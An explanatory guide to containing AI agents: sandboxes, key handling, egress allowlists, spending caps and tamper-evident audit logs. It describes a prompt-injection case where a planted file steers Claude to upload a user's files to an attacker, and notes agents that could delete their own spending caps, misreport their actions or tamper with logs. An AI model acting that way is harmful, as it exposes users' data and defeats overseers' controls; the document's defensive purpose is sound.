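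OpenAI also hosts environments for agents that other companies build. The developer supplies input files and set-up commands, and OpenAI says the agent doesn't start if a command fails. A developer can therefore use a set-up command to check that the right data is in place before paying for a run. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists similar controls for Claude Code's cloud sessions, including levels of network access, set-up scripts and caching.

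*AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba service that goes further than a container by giving each session its own virtual machine, running Windows, Linux or Android, and destroying the whole machine when the session ends. By default, the service's network rules reject incoming connections and connections between sessions. These rules protect customers from one another but don't control outgoing traffic, so a customer worried about data leaving the machine has to check the outgoing rules separately.

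A customer can also defeat the isolation by putting several agents in one environment. OpenAI warns developers who host their own environments that agents sharing one can reach the same files and credentials. A failure in one agent's run can then damage the other agents' work.

### Where the keys go

An operator has several places to put a credential, and they give quite different protection.

The worst choice is to put an ordinary long-lived key inside the sandbox, where anything the agent runs can read and copy it. A key with limited permissions is better. For example, OpenAI's self-hosted agents need a key inside the environment to connect to the service, and OpenAI says that code written by the agent can read it. But the key can only connect environments, so a thief would gain little.

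Codex removes secrets after set-up. This works when only the set-up needs them and the customer has put each value in the right place. *Codex CLI in Docker* (2026), a third-party guide, stresses that environment variables, which are named settings available to every program in the container, stay readable throughout the task. The agent can therefore read a database password stored as an environment variable instead of a secret.

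If the agent needs access while it works, a proxy or broker outside the sandbox can add the key to approved requests. Tracekit Box's placeholders and OpenAI's vault credentials both work this way. For websites, AgentBay can instead have the agent stop at the login page so that a person can take over and type the password.

With all of these methods, the agent can't copy the key, but it can still use it. Suppose the GitHub token behind a proxy has permission to delete repositories. The agent never sees the token, but it can send a deletion request with the placeholder, and the proxy will attach the real one. Similarly, an agent that gets the browser back after a human login can do whatever the account can. Keeping the key outside the environment prevents misuse after the run and from other machines, but the operator has to narrow what the key permits to limit misuse during the run.

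### Egress control and what an allowed address permits

Egress control usually relies on an allowlist of addresses that the sandbox may contact, and requests to any other address fail. In Tracekit Box, a request to an unlisted address waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it, and nothing inside the virtual machine can give that approval. The proxy also looks up addresses itself, because a look-up sends the requested name to outside servers and can therefore carry data out even if no connection follows.

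Anthropic learned from an outside security report that an allowlist permits more than it appears to. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service at api.anthropic.com to reach the model, but the same address also accepts file uploads. The report showed that a malicious file in the user's folder, containing hidden instructions and an attacker's key for the service, could get Claude to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on the list. The virtual machine and the allowlist both worked as designed, but the allowlist wasn't designed to check whose account received the data.

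Anthropic's engineers concluded that putting an address on the list grants access to every function available there. They added a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that passes a request to Anthropic's service only if it carries the token issued to that machine. The proxy had to be inside the machine because a request from Cowork looks the same to the servers as one from any other customer.

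Other common entries have the same problem. A developer might allow a package site so that the agent can install software, assuming that the site can only be used for downloads. Ghosh notes that some package services, including the one for the Go programming language, fetch material from elsewhere on request, so they can relay data from the sandbox to a third party. Sites that host many people's projects are also a risk, because a stranger can have an account there.

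Narrower rules help. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* tells customers to allow only the necessary domains and methods, where the method is the part of a web request that distinguishes fetching a page from submitting data. A rule that permits fetching but not submitting would have stopped the Cowork upload, but it would also have cut Cowork off from the model. Fetching can also leak data, because the requested address can contain it.

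The proxy can apply rules like these only if it can read the request, and most web traffic is encrypted. On an ordinary encrypted connection, Tracekit Box's proxy can read little more than the server's name. To read more, it has to decrypt the traffic and re-encrypt it, which it does for addresses that receive a secret. This gives the operator finer control but adds another custom component that handles everything in plain text. For an agent that can do its job offline, having no network is simpler and safer, so Codex's default seems right.

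### What destruction removes, and what remains

Destroying the environment deletes everything that existed only inside it, including planted programs and keys written to disk, whether or not anyone knew they were there. This is the main advantage over cleaning a compromised machine, which requires finding every planted program.

Several things remain:

- Data that left over the network. The recipient still has it, and any emails, payments or database changes that the agent made through outside services also stand.
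- Keys that someone copied. Deleting the disk deletes one copy, but the key keeps working until it expires or the operator revokes it.
- Mounted folders. These are the user's own files, made visible inside the sandbox.
- The patch, if someone accepts it.
- Shared caches. Codex saves a prepared environment for up to 12 hours to avoid repeating the set-up, and OpenAI's *Cloud environments* says that business customers share this cache among everyone with access to the environment. If the set-up script installs a bad package, every run that starts from the cache gets it.
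- The agent's memory. Anthropic counts saved notes, instruction files, shared folders and the stored state of scheduled agents among the material that carries over between sessions. A planted instruction in any of them loads again each time the agent starts, in a brand-new sandbox.

A snapshot taken before the agent starts is a clean starting point, but a later one may not be. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes how E2B's snapshots of a running sandbox capture its files, memory and running processes. If the agent started a harmful background process before the snapshot was taken, restoring the snapshot restores that process too.

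An operator can therefore check whether an environment is really disposable by listing everything the next run will read and identifying what the last run could have changed. If that includes a cache, a notes file or a shared folder, damage can pass from one run to the next.

### Agents that need to keep their state

Starting fresh is quick for a job that needs a few standard packages, but it can be exasperatingly slow for a large project. In *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer reports that preparing an application written in Elixir often took 13 minutes or longer, so a change of a few lines took 15. This is one complaint about one service, but slow compilers and large datasets are common. People who face such delays every day will look for a way to keep the environment between runs.

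A sandbox that is kept running occupies memory while the agent waits for the model to reply. This may not matter on a large server. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports about 50 megabytes for an idle container and 200 at peak, so 512 of them used 5% of one machine's memory. Memory matters more for microVMs on small hosts. *TenonAgent* (2026) tested hosts with 8 to 16 gigabytes, and only 20–70% of attempts succeeded when all the microVMs stayed in memory. Reclaiming memory from waiting microVMs let the work finish three to four times faster than reserving a fixed share for each agent.

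Saving a snapshot at the end of a session and restoring it later avoids both repeating the long set-up and keeping an idle machine in memory. Research systems such as *DeltaBox* (2026) aim to do this in milliseconds. But restoring a snapshot doesn't undo actions outside the environment. If an agent sends an invoice and the operator then restores a snapshot from before it was sent, the agent has no record of the invoice and may send it again. Restoring the previous day's machine every morning is also hardly more secure than leaving it running.

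Personal assistants are the hardest case because their runs have no natural end. The OpenClaw-style agents that Pirch and colleagues studied run in an endless loop on the user's system, waiting for messages and scheduled events. They have the credentials for the user's accounts, keep long-term memory, and can install new skills or change their own code. Wiping everything after each message would remove most of what people install them for.

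An assistant doesn't need to keep all its state in one place. Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps the harness and the log outside the container, so a session can outlast any one container. An assistant could similarly keep its memory in a small external store and run each piece of code in a fresh sandbox. Planted programs and stray processes would then disappear after each task, and only the memory would carry over. A few pages of plain text are much easier to inspect than a whole disk, but a person still has to read them, and Anthropic expects to rely more on classifiers that screen this material when a session starts. Because such classifiers miss so much, the memory shouldn't hold anything that grants permissions. An attacker could do little harm by rewriting a note that the user prefers short emails, but a rule that payments under $500 need no approval should be in the harness, where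 the agent can't edit it.

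## How time, compute and spending limits work

Destroying an environment doesn't recover the money or time an agent spent in it. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of overspending from the public issue trackers of agent frameworks and tools. In one, Claude Code got stuck in a loop compacting its own conversation (summarising it to free up space), costing one user $235 in four days. The largest loss, about $2,150, also fell on one user. Developers often fixed such faults quickly, within two days for the Claude Code loop, but only after someone had paid for them. Khan selected projects partly because their users had complained about costs, so the collection shows that overspending recurs but not how common it is.

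OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software vulnerabilities, calls this risk "unbounded consumption" and included it in its 2025 list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. Besides runaway loops, the category covers outsiders who flood a service with requests to take it down or run up its owner's bill, and people who query a model so heavily that they can copy it.

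### Limits in the prompt and in the harness

The weakest limit is an instruction in the prompt, such as "spend no more than $5". Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a more refined version in which the model sees a running countdown of the tokens left for its task. The countdown helps the model pace its work and finish with a usable summary. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap", because Claude may overrun it when stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing. Like any rule in a prompt, the budget works only if the model follows it.

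A cap in the harness is ordinary code, so no text can keep it from stopping the agent. But it can leave a lot of spending uncounted. The dollar cap in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents covers only the current call to the toolkit. According to Anthropic, earlier spending in a resumed session doesn't count toward the cap, and clearing the conversation resets the budget. A script that resumes a stuck job every hour with a $10 cap could therefore spend nearly $240 a day without reaching the cap.

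The harness also can't count a reply's cost until the reply arrives, so spending can exceed the cap. A developer who blogs as LinuxJedi gave Claude Code a one-cent cap and asked for a 2,000-word essay on bees. The program stopped with a budget error after one turn, which had cost about eight cents.

Some faults disable a harness cap altogether. If a tool call hangs, a counter that advances once per step stops advancing. An agent that can edit its own harness, as the OpenClaw-style assistants can, could delete the cap. A hard limit therefore has to keep working when the harness fails.

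### Control groups and deadlines

On Linux, control groups enforce the innermost hard limits. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes them as a way to organise processes in a hierarchy and distribute the machine's resources among them. The operator puts the agent's processes in a group and sets its limits from outside the sandbox. New processes start in their parent's group, so the limits also cover any processes the agent's scripts start.

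If a group of processes reaches its memory limit and the kernel can't free enough memory, the kernel kills a process in the group. A processor limit only slows the group down. With an allowance of half a processor, the group can use 50 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 and then has to wait. If the group reaches its limit on the number of processes, the kernel refuses to create more. This stops a script from copying itself endlessly, but the existing copies keep running.

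These limits protect the other programs on the machine but do little to end a run. If the kernel kills a process such as a test suite for using too much memory, the agent may start it again. An agent stuck in a loop of model calls spends most of its time waiting for replies, so its bill may keep growing without it ever coming near a processor limit.

A wall-clock deadline ends the run whatever the harness is doing, because the scheduler, the software that starts jobs on a group of machines, measures elapsed time and stops the job. Kubernetes, a widely used scheduler for containers, first signals the processes to exit, then kills any that remain after a grace period, 30 seconds by default. The deadline has to cover the whole job, including restarts. If every restart gets a fresh hour, a job that crashes after 50 minutes can keep restarting forever.

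A deadline also limits spending indirectly. An agent that spends $0.50 a minute can spend at most $30 in an hour, unless it starts helpers.

### Caps on steps and tokens

A cap on steps is simple to add, but it is a poor substitute for a cap on money. The harness resends the whole transcript at every step, so later steps cost more than earlier ones. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 20-step run sends 420,000 tokens in total and a 40-step run sends 1.64 million, nearly four times as many, although providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed.

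Khan tested five set-ups with a faulty retry loop and a budget of two cents. Three were popular frameworks that capped only steps or turns, a fourth added a spending check inside the harness, and a fifth used a proxy that tracked spending. All five went over budget in every one of their 30 runs. In a further test with a budget of about half a cent, an Anthropic model with step caps exceeded the budget by as much as 1,395%.

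Those 30 runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so they were close to 30 copies of one observation. The budgets were also so small that a single call could use up much of the money. But the two spending checks failed because they added up the cost after each reply, which always lets through the call that exceeds the limit, whatever the size of the budget.

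Providers also let the caller cap the output of each request. This is a hard limit, since the reply stops when it reaches the cap, but it doesn't limit how many requests an agent can make.

### Gateways and provider caps

A gateway is a server between the agents and the model provider. It holds the real key and can meter each user separately. Anthropic provides one for companies whose developers share a single account. Without it, one runaway group of agents could use up the whole organisation's allowance. Before each request, the gateway looks up what the developer has spent in the current day, week or month, and refuses the request if the total is over the cap.

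Two of the gateway's settings could surprise an operator. A cap on a group applies to each member, so a $100 daily cap on a group of 50 contractors permits $5,000 a day in total. And if its database doesn't respond within two seconds, the gateway lets requests through by default. This keeps developers working during an outage, but the option to refuse requests seems better for unattended agents, since a few hours' delay usually does less harm than a night of unlimited spending.

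The company that hosts the agent can enforce a cap for each run. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar limit that covers model tokens, web searches and running time. Before each model request, the platform checks the total spent and pauses the run if the total has reached the budget. A request already in progress finishes, so a run with a 50-cent budget might stop at 53 cents. The budget applies to each run separately, so an agent scheduled to start every hour with a $20 budget could spend $480 a day.

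The broadest caps apply to whole accounts or projects, and many only send an alert. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both spend alerts, which let requests continue, and hard limits, which make them fail. Customers have to switch on the hard limit. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes limits for an organisation or a workspace that block requests.

Google Cloud long had only budgets that send alerts, and it still offers them. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a newer type that pauses a service. Each cap covers one service in one project, and only four services are eligible, which don't include virtual machines or storage. On Amazon's cloud, a budget mainly sends notifications, but customers can attach a policy that blocks the creation of new resources.

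| Control | At the limit | Delay or excess |
|---|---|---|
| Task budget (Anthropic) | the model should wind down but may continue | no enforcement |
| Session budget (Anthropic) | the run pauses | one request per parallel thread |
| Gateway cap (Anthropic) | the developer's next requests fail | requests already in progress |
| Spend alert (OpenAI) | work continues | no enforcement |
| Hard spend limit (OpenAI) | requests fail | "not instantaneous" |
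| Alerts-only budget (Google Cloud) | work continues | no enforcement |
| Spend cap (Google Cloud) | new use of one service pauses | varies by service |
| Budget with a blocking policy (AWS) | new resources fail, existing ones continue | hours |

Providers change how these controls work, so the wording matters. Willison (2024) welcomed a monthly cap for OpenAI projects and quoted the company's promise that requests above it "will be rejected". A thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes a different version, in which the same kind of budget was a "soft" threshold and requests continued past it. OpenAI now offers both hard caps and soft thresholds. An operator who set a cap in 2024 and hasn't checked it since could easily be wrong about what it does. The safest check is to set a very low limit on a test project and see whether requests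 fail.

### How far spending overshoots a cap

A cap acts on the spending it knows about, and that figure is always somewhat out of date. The metering delay is the time between spending a resource and the spending being counted. Agents keep working during the delay, so

overshoot ≈ spending rate × metering delay

Suppose 40 agents run in parallel and each spends $0.50 a minute, for a total of $20 a minute. If the meter is six minutes behind, they spend another $120 between reaching the cap and being stopped. With a $500 cap the bill is $620, and with a $50 cap it is $170. The overshoot is $120 in both cases, so it is proportionally larger when the cap is small.

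Six minutes is a realistic delay. When Google introduced spending caps for its Gemini models, the caps had a delay of about ten minutes, and users paid for any spending over the cap in that time (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). At $20 a minute, the 40 agents would overspend by $200. According to AWS, Amazon's budget data typically updates every 8 to 12 hours, so the agents could spend $9,600 to $14,400 between updates.

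Google advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford. For these agents, the margin would have to be $200. An operator can also reduce the spending rate by running fewer agents at once or limiting tokens per minute. If a rate limit holds all 40 agents to a total of $5 a minute, a six-minute delay costs at most $30. The rate in the formula should be the highest the account permits, because a runaway agent may spend much faster than a normal one.

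### Reserving the money before each call

Counting faster reduces the overshoot, but to remove it, the gateway has to reserve the highest possible price of a call before sending it. It calculates that price from the input length and the output cap. If the remaining budget is too small, the gateway refuses the call. Otherwise it deducts the full amount, sends the call, and returns the unused part to the budget when the reply arrives.

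If a model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a call with 20,000 input tokens and an output cap of 8,000 tokens can cost at most $0.10 + $0.20 = $0.30. If the reply is only 1,000 tokens, the call actually costs $0.125, and the gateway returns the other $0.175 to the budget. Total spending can't exceed the budget because the gateway only sends a call if the remaining budget covers its maximum price.

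This scheme holds back more money than the calls use. When all 40 agents have a call in progress, the gateway holds back $12, although the calls will cost only about $5. With a $100 budget, it starts refusing calls when actual spending is around $88. Agents that can wait for refunds will use most of the remainder, but if they give up at the first refusal, some of the money goes unused.

Higher output caps make the problem worse. Anthropic recommends allowing at least 64,000 output tokens per request when Claude reasons at its highest effort settings. At $25 per million tokens, the gateway would have to reserve $1.60 for each reply, or $64 for 40 agents, even if most replies are short.

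In Khan's live test of reservation, an agent had 40 small tasks and a budget of five cents. It completed 22 tasks and the software refused the other 18, leaving about a fifth of the budget unspent. All 40 tasks would have cost an estimated 7.3 cents. Across several thousand calls, Khan's default estimate averaged 6.2 times the real cost, with a median of 2.5 times. Having the provider count the tokens exactly brought the estimate close to the real cost but added roughly one to two seconds per call, which could mean several extra minutes for an agent that makes hundreds of calls.

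The guarantee holds only if the estimate is a true maximum. In 160 runs at several randomness settings, none went over budget. But Khan excludes reasoning models, because some providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the output cap doesn't cover. Anthropic describes its own per-request cap as a limit on total output, so an operator has to check what each provider's cap covers. Prices can also change during a run, and the scheme can't count money an agent spends through a service outside the gateway.

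None of this needs elaborate software. For a single agent, a counter of four lines in Python did as well as Khan's own system.

### One budget for the whole tree

Spending limits, like limits on damage, have to cover an agent and all its sub-agents together. Docker's *Budget* describes a limit on the total money, tokens or working time used by all agents in a run, but a run has no budget unless the developer sets one. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) builds hierarchical budgets into the runtime, so a sub-agent's spending also counts against the agents above it.

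Sub-agents that share a budget can overspend it when their calls overlap. Khan gave three sub-agents a common budget of 60 units, each unit a thousandth of a cent. A call cost 23 units, so there was enough for two. But in all 30 trials, all three sub-agents checked the balance before any of them had recorded its spending, and together they spent 69 units. Making the check and the deduction one indivisible operation prevents this, because a second sub-agent can't read the balance until the first has deducted the cost of its call. With that change, no trial went over budget.

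Dividing the money in advance also prevents the overspending, but it can leave too little in each share. When Khan split 60 units equally among three sub-agents, each had 20, but the software had to reserve 31 for a call, so none of them could make one. With a total of 100 units, each share was 33 and all three calls went through. A common pool suits jobs where nobody knows in advance which part will be expensive, while separate shares keep one sub-agent from spending the others' money.

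Operators who write their own spending cap also have to base it on the right figure. According to Anthropic, the "usage" field in its toolkit leaves out sub-agents, while the total cost includes them. A cap based on "usage" would miss most of the spending in a job that delegates heavily.

### Retries and leftover processes

Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. If a tool's library, the harness and the scheduler all try three times, one failing call can become 27 attempts. Retry loops are the largest group in Khan's wider catalogue, with 27 of 110 entries, though two people sorting the entries by cause agreed only moderately. Setting one retry allowance for the whole run, and counting each attempt against the budget, prevents this.

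A harness can get stuck in a loop when a service refuses its requests. Web services return error code 429 when requests arrive too quickly, and the normal response is to wait and try again. OpenAI also uses this code when a project has no money left. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* tells developers to check the more specific error, since retrying doesn't help with a spending limit. Anthropic's gateway adds a marker telling the client not to retry. A harness that ignores these signals may keep retrying all weekend, paying nothing for the model but keeping its sandbox busy and filling its log with errors.

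Retrying an action is riskier when it changes something outside the agent's environment. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through, so sending the request again could pay twice. In Zhang's design, the runtime records the intended action before sending it. After a crash, it marks any action without a confirmed result as unknown and doesn't repeat it automatically.

If the operator stops an agent by killing only its harness, a web server or download that the agent started in the background can keep running as an orphaned process. The operator can prevent this by killing every process in the control group or destroying the whole virtual machine.

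Neither method shuts down what the agent has rented elsewhere. If the agent started ten cloud machines for a test, they keep running after the sandbox is gone. Google's spending caps don't pause machines or storage, and the agent can't shut the machines down once its budget has run out. Giving every rented machine an expiry time when it starts is therefore safer than relying on the agent to shut it down.

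### Stopping halfway through a change

Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new system in batches. It copies each batch, checks it and deletes the originals. If the limit stops it between the copy and the deletion, some customers are in both systems, and a billing program that reads both might charge them twice.

A database transaction solves part of the problem by grouping several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. But a transaction usually covers only one database. For longer jobs, the agent can save its progress after each complete batch, so that a later run can continue from there.

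Two limits work better than one. At the lower limit, the harness lets the current step finish but starts no new work, and the agent writes down what remains to be done. At the upper limit, the infrastructure stops the run regardless. Anthropic's countdown can help with the lower limit, but only the upper limit is a hard limit.

Pausing a run that reaches its limit is often better than killing it. When a run reaches its session budget on Anthropic's platform, the platform keeps the sandbox and still accepts the results of tool calls already under way, but rejects new instructions. The work resumes if the operator raises the budget. Pausing preserves the agent's progress, but it can also leave a task unfinished, such as a transfer of customer records, so somebody needs to look at the run soon.

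An account-wide cap that stops an agent also stops everything else on the account. OpenAI warns that a hard limit can interrupt production traffic, so a runaway test agent could take down a customer service chatbot. Giving agents their own project avoids this. If an administrator lifts Google's cap to restore a service, the cap doesn't trigger again that month unless someone raises the amount. Someone in a hurry could easily skip that step and leave a runaway agent with no cap.

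### Choosing the limit

Anthropic recommends setting its task budgets by running a representative set of tasks without a budget, recording how much each one uses, and starting from the 99th percentile, the level that 99% of runs stay below. This method also works for choosing initial hard limits.

Suppose runs take ten minutes on average and 1% take longer than 50 minutes. At 500 runs a day, a 50-minute limit will stop about five normal runs a day. Because each has used 50 minutes, that 1% of runs accounts for about 5% of all running time, and the work is wasted if nobody can resume it. These may also be the hardest tasks, where a finished result would have been worth the most.

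The measurement needs a fair number of runs, because in a sample of 100 the 99th percentile depends on only one or two of them. The sample should exclude runs that were out of control, which push the limit up, and runs that an earlier limit cut short, which don't show how long the work takes. Different jobs also need different limits. A limit that suits a large code migration would let an agent that sorts email run for hours after something had gone wrong.

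Anthropic warned in an earlier version of its guidance that when Claude can see that its budget is obviously too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, it may refuse the task, narrow it or stop early. In that case, Anthropic recommended raising the budget before looking for other causes. An operator who measures only spending could mistake the resulting savings for efficiency, so it helps to also track how many tasks the agent completes.

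The operator can use the lengths of normal runs to see how low a time limit can go without interrupting useful work, but not how much damage an agent could do within that limit. If an agent could do serious harm faster than it does its normal work, the operator has to reduce its access instead.

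## How action logs are recorded and protected

When a limit stops an agent halfway through moving customer records, someone has to find out which batches it copied, which originals it deleted and whether it changed anything else. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so the agent's own summary is a poor guide and the operator needs records that other software made during the run.

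### Where the records come from

Suppose an agent writes and runs a script that deletes 300 files and prints "done". The transcript contains the script's text and a single tool call, but no list of the deleted files, so the operator needs another record to get that list.

| Source | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | what the model read, the reasons it wrote, the calls it requested | what a script did after it started |
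| Harness events | approvals, refusals, retries, start and stop times | anything that bypasses the harness |
| Operating-system events | programs started, files opened or deleted | the purpose, and effects on other machines |
| Network proxy | destination, time and size of each request | the contents of most encrypted traffic |
| Identity and cloud control-plane logs | which account received a key, and what it created, changed or deleted | which of several agents used a shared account |
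| Cost meter | tokens and money spent, even by a forgotten run | what the money achieved |

The transcript is the only record of what the model was given, so it has to be complete. A harness often summarises a long conversation, which loses information. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept only 17% of the users' constraints on average. If the operator saves only the latest prompt, the record may omit an instruction the user gave, such as "don't touch the billing table". The chat window isn't a substitute for the full transcript. Pirch and colleagues note that which parts of the transcript a user sees depends on the channel and its settings.

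The control plane is the part of a cloud service through which customers create, change and delete resources. Its log is valuable because the cloud provider writes it, out of the agent's reach, and keeps writing it after the sandbox is gone. If an agent rents ten machines and never shuts them down, the log will show that it rented them. But the default settings can leave gaps. Amazon's CloudTrail normally records the deletion of a whole storage bucket, but it records the deletion of single files in the bucket only if the customer turns that on.

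These records are much more useful if the operator can match them to each other. The simplest way is to issue a separate scoped key for each run, so that the cloud log identifies the run as well as the account. If five agents share one long-lived key and one of them deletes a storage bucket, an investigator has to guess from the timing which one did it.

### What one entry contains

Here is an invented entry for one tool call by the agent that moves customer records:

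| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 41, 12 November 2026, 14:03:07.412 UTC |
| Run and parent run | r-8842, started by r-8840 |
| Agent and model version | record-mover 3.2; model requested and model that replied |
| Authority | J. Ortiz, approval A-117, use 1 of 1; key valid until 15:00 |
| Tool | database query, call 19 |
| Arguments | delete batch 7 from the old customer table |
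| Policy decision | allowed by rule 12, version 4 |
| Result | success, 1,204 rows deleted |
| Cost | 21,300 input and 410 output tokens, $0.12 |

The log records the parent run to connect a helper's action to the agent that started the helper. It records both the model version the harness requested and the version that answered, because the provider may use a different one.

Shah and Kathrotia describe a fault in which an agent retries a step or resumes after a crash and uses a single approval several times. The log entry therefore records how many times an approval has been used, as well as who gave it. If approval A-117 appears a second time, the approver authorized only one of the two deletions.

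The harness should log refused actions too. Ten refused attempts to open a password file do no damage, but they are a good reason to stop the run. The result field needs values for success, failure and "unknown", the last for requests that time out.

Many existing logs lack basic fields. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, researchers replayed saved agent runs through a program that checks whether events happened in the required order, such as approval before deletion. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag types of action that looked risky.

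Saving storage is rarely a good reason to leave fields out. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte per thousand, because they hold identifiers and pointers to the full text instead of the text itself. Agents that operate a browser or desktop are the exception. The operator has to save screenshots because past screens can't be retrieved later, and a thousand screenshots can take hundreds of megabytes or more.

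### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, so one company's analysis tools can read data from another company's software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a list of named attributes. Spans can contain other spans, so a span for a whole run might contain one for each model request and one for each tool call.

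OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span called invoke_agent, with attributes for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested, the model that generated the response, and the tokens used. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines execute_tool for tool calls, with attributes for the tool's name and the call's identifier.

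OpenTelemetry makes it optional to record a tool call's arguments and result. It also advises software makers not to record prompts and replies unless the user asks for them, because they are large and often sensitive. This default is reasonable for measuring speed and errors, but anyone who wants an audit trail has to turn on content recording. Otherwise, if an agent wipes a disk with a shell command, the record may show only that it used the shell for two seconds without an error.

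Even then, the two spans have no standard attribute for the person who gave permission, the rule that allowed the call, or the cost in dollars, all of which appear in the example entry. Operators can add their own attributes, but another company's tools won't be able to interpret them.

The standard attributes also change. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in five successive versions. One change replaced the attribute for the provider's name. An audit query that uses the old name finds nothing in newer logs, and a reviewer can easily mistake that for a clean result. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the OpenTelemetry project moved these conventions into their own repository in June 2026. In August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. They are still worth using, but each log should include the version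 it follows.

Wang, whose employer sells a gateway for model traffic, acknowledges that a gateway can log every model request that passes through it, but not the agent's local commands or any request that takes another route. An operator who relies on the gateway alone would have no record of what cleanup.py did.

### Getting entries out before the environment is gone

OpenTelemetry's software normally sends a span only after the operation has ended, and it collects spans into batches, by default every five seconds. If a hard limit kills the harness in the middle of a tool call, the record of that call may never leave the machine. That is often the very call an investigator wants. An audit trail therefore needs a stricter path:

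1. Before executing a tool call, the harness writes an entry with the planned action and sends it to a collector outside the sandbox.
2. The collector numbers the entry, adds its own time, stores it and confirms receipt.
3. The harness executes the call and sends a second entry with the result.
4. At the end of the run, the harness sends a closing entry with the total count, and the collector checks that none are missing.
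5. The scheduler then destroys the environment.

The collector accepts new entries but can't change or delete old ones, and the storage behind it should work the same way. Some cloud storage has a lock that stops everyone, including the account's administrators, from deleting a file before a set date. The agent has no key to the collector or the storage. Shah and Kathrotia add that the log must be separate from the agent's session history, because a rollback removes recent steps from that history. If the two were the same file, undoing a bad action would also erase the evidence of it.

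On a developer's laptop, the harness and the agent's commands often run under the same user account, so the agent can edit a local log file. Sending each entry off the laptop as soon as it is written protects the entries already sent, but an agent that can tamper with the harness could still falsify later ones.

If the collector stops responding, the operator has to choose between stopping work and continuing without the control, as with a spending gateway. The choice can depend on the action. The agent can read a file while the log entry waits in a queue, but it should wait for the collector's confirmation before deleting anything or making a payment. This wait is usually short compared with the time the model takes to reply.

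A crashed run never sends its closing log entry, so the scheduler should cut the environment's network connection and keep the disk until someone has copied what is left on it. The copying should have a deadline so that old disks don't pile up. Operating-system events need the same protection because they may exist only in the virtual machine's memory until a program sends them out.

Shah and Kathrotia list two gaps that their design leaves open. An attacker can steer the agent toward an unlogged channel, or flood the harness with events until log entries get lost. The collector can at least count the entries it drops, so that an investigator knows the log is incomplete. Many monitoring systems also keep only a sample of their traces to save money, and an operator who needs an audit trail has to turn sampling off.

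### Hash chains

Append-only storage keeps the agent from editing the log, but whoever runs the storage may have a reason to change an embarrassing entry. A hash chain makes such edits detectable.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a modern function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

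h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the fingerprint stored with entry i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The third fingerprint depends on the third entry and on h(2), which depends on the second entry and on h(1), and so on back to h(0).

The fingerprints in this example are invented and shortened to four characters. The last column contains the fingerprints that would result if someone changed entry 2 to "delete 12 rows".

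| i | Entry | Original h(i) | h(i) after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | copy batch 7 | 7c1a | 7c1a |
| 2 | delete 1,204 rows | e05b | 39d2 |
| 3 | end of run | 4f88 | b617 |

If the editor changes only the text of entry 2, anyone who recomputes its fingerprint gets 39d2, which doesn't match the stored e05b. If the editor replaces that fingerprint too, the one for entry 3 no longer matches. But the editor can also recompute every fingerprint from entry 2 onward, because the formula is public and the computation takes a fraction of a second. The forged chain is then consistent, and the only sign of the edit is that it ends in b617 instead of the original 4f88.

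So the chain proves little unless someone else has a copy of 4f88, called an anchor. The operator might send the latest fingerprint to another company every minute, or have a separate service sign it with a key that the log's administrators don't hold. Shah and Kathrotia describe a recorder that can post its fingerprints to a public ledger. In tests on synthetic data, it detected edits, deletions and reordering.

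Removing the end of a log is easier than editing the middle. Entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves, so without an outside copy of h(3) nobody can tell that a third entry existed. Even with an anchor every minute, up to a minute of entries can be removed undetected. A missing closing entry may indicate that entries were removed, but a crash can also leave a log without one.

The chain also doesn't help with actions that were never logged. The 300 deletions by cleanup.py left one accurate entry in the harness's log, and the chain protects that entry but doesn't record the individual deletions. If a bug makes the harness record a refused call as allowed, the chain preserves the mistake. The best check on omissions and false entries is a second record from a source that doesn't depend on the harness, such as a cloud provider's list of deleted files.

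Shah and Kathrotia's design is not meant to protect against a compromised harness or an operator who can rewrite the store. This may be acceptable for an operator investigating its own agent, but a customer who suspects the operator of hiding something needs a third party to hold the anchor.

### When isolation blinds the security team

Endpoint detection and response software watches the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. It could detect that Cowork's virtual machine was running but couldn't inspect the programs inside it.

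Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs after a run, which is too late to stop it. The company concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

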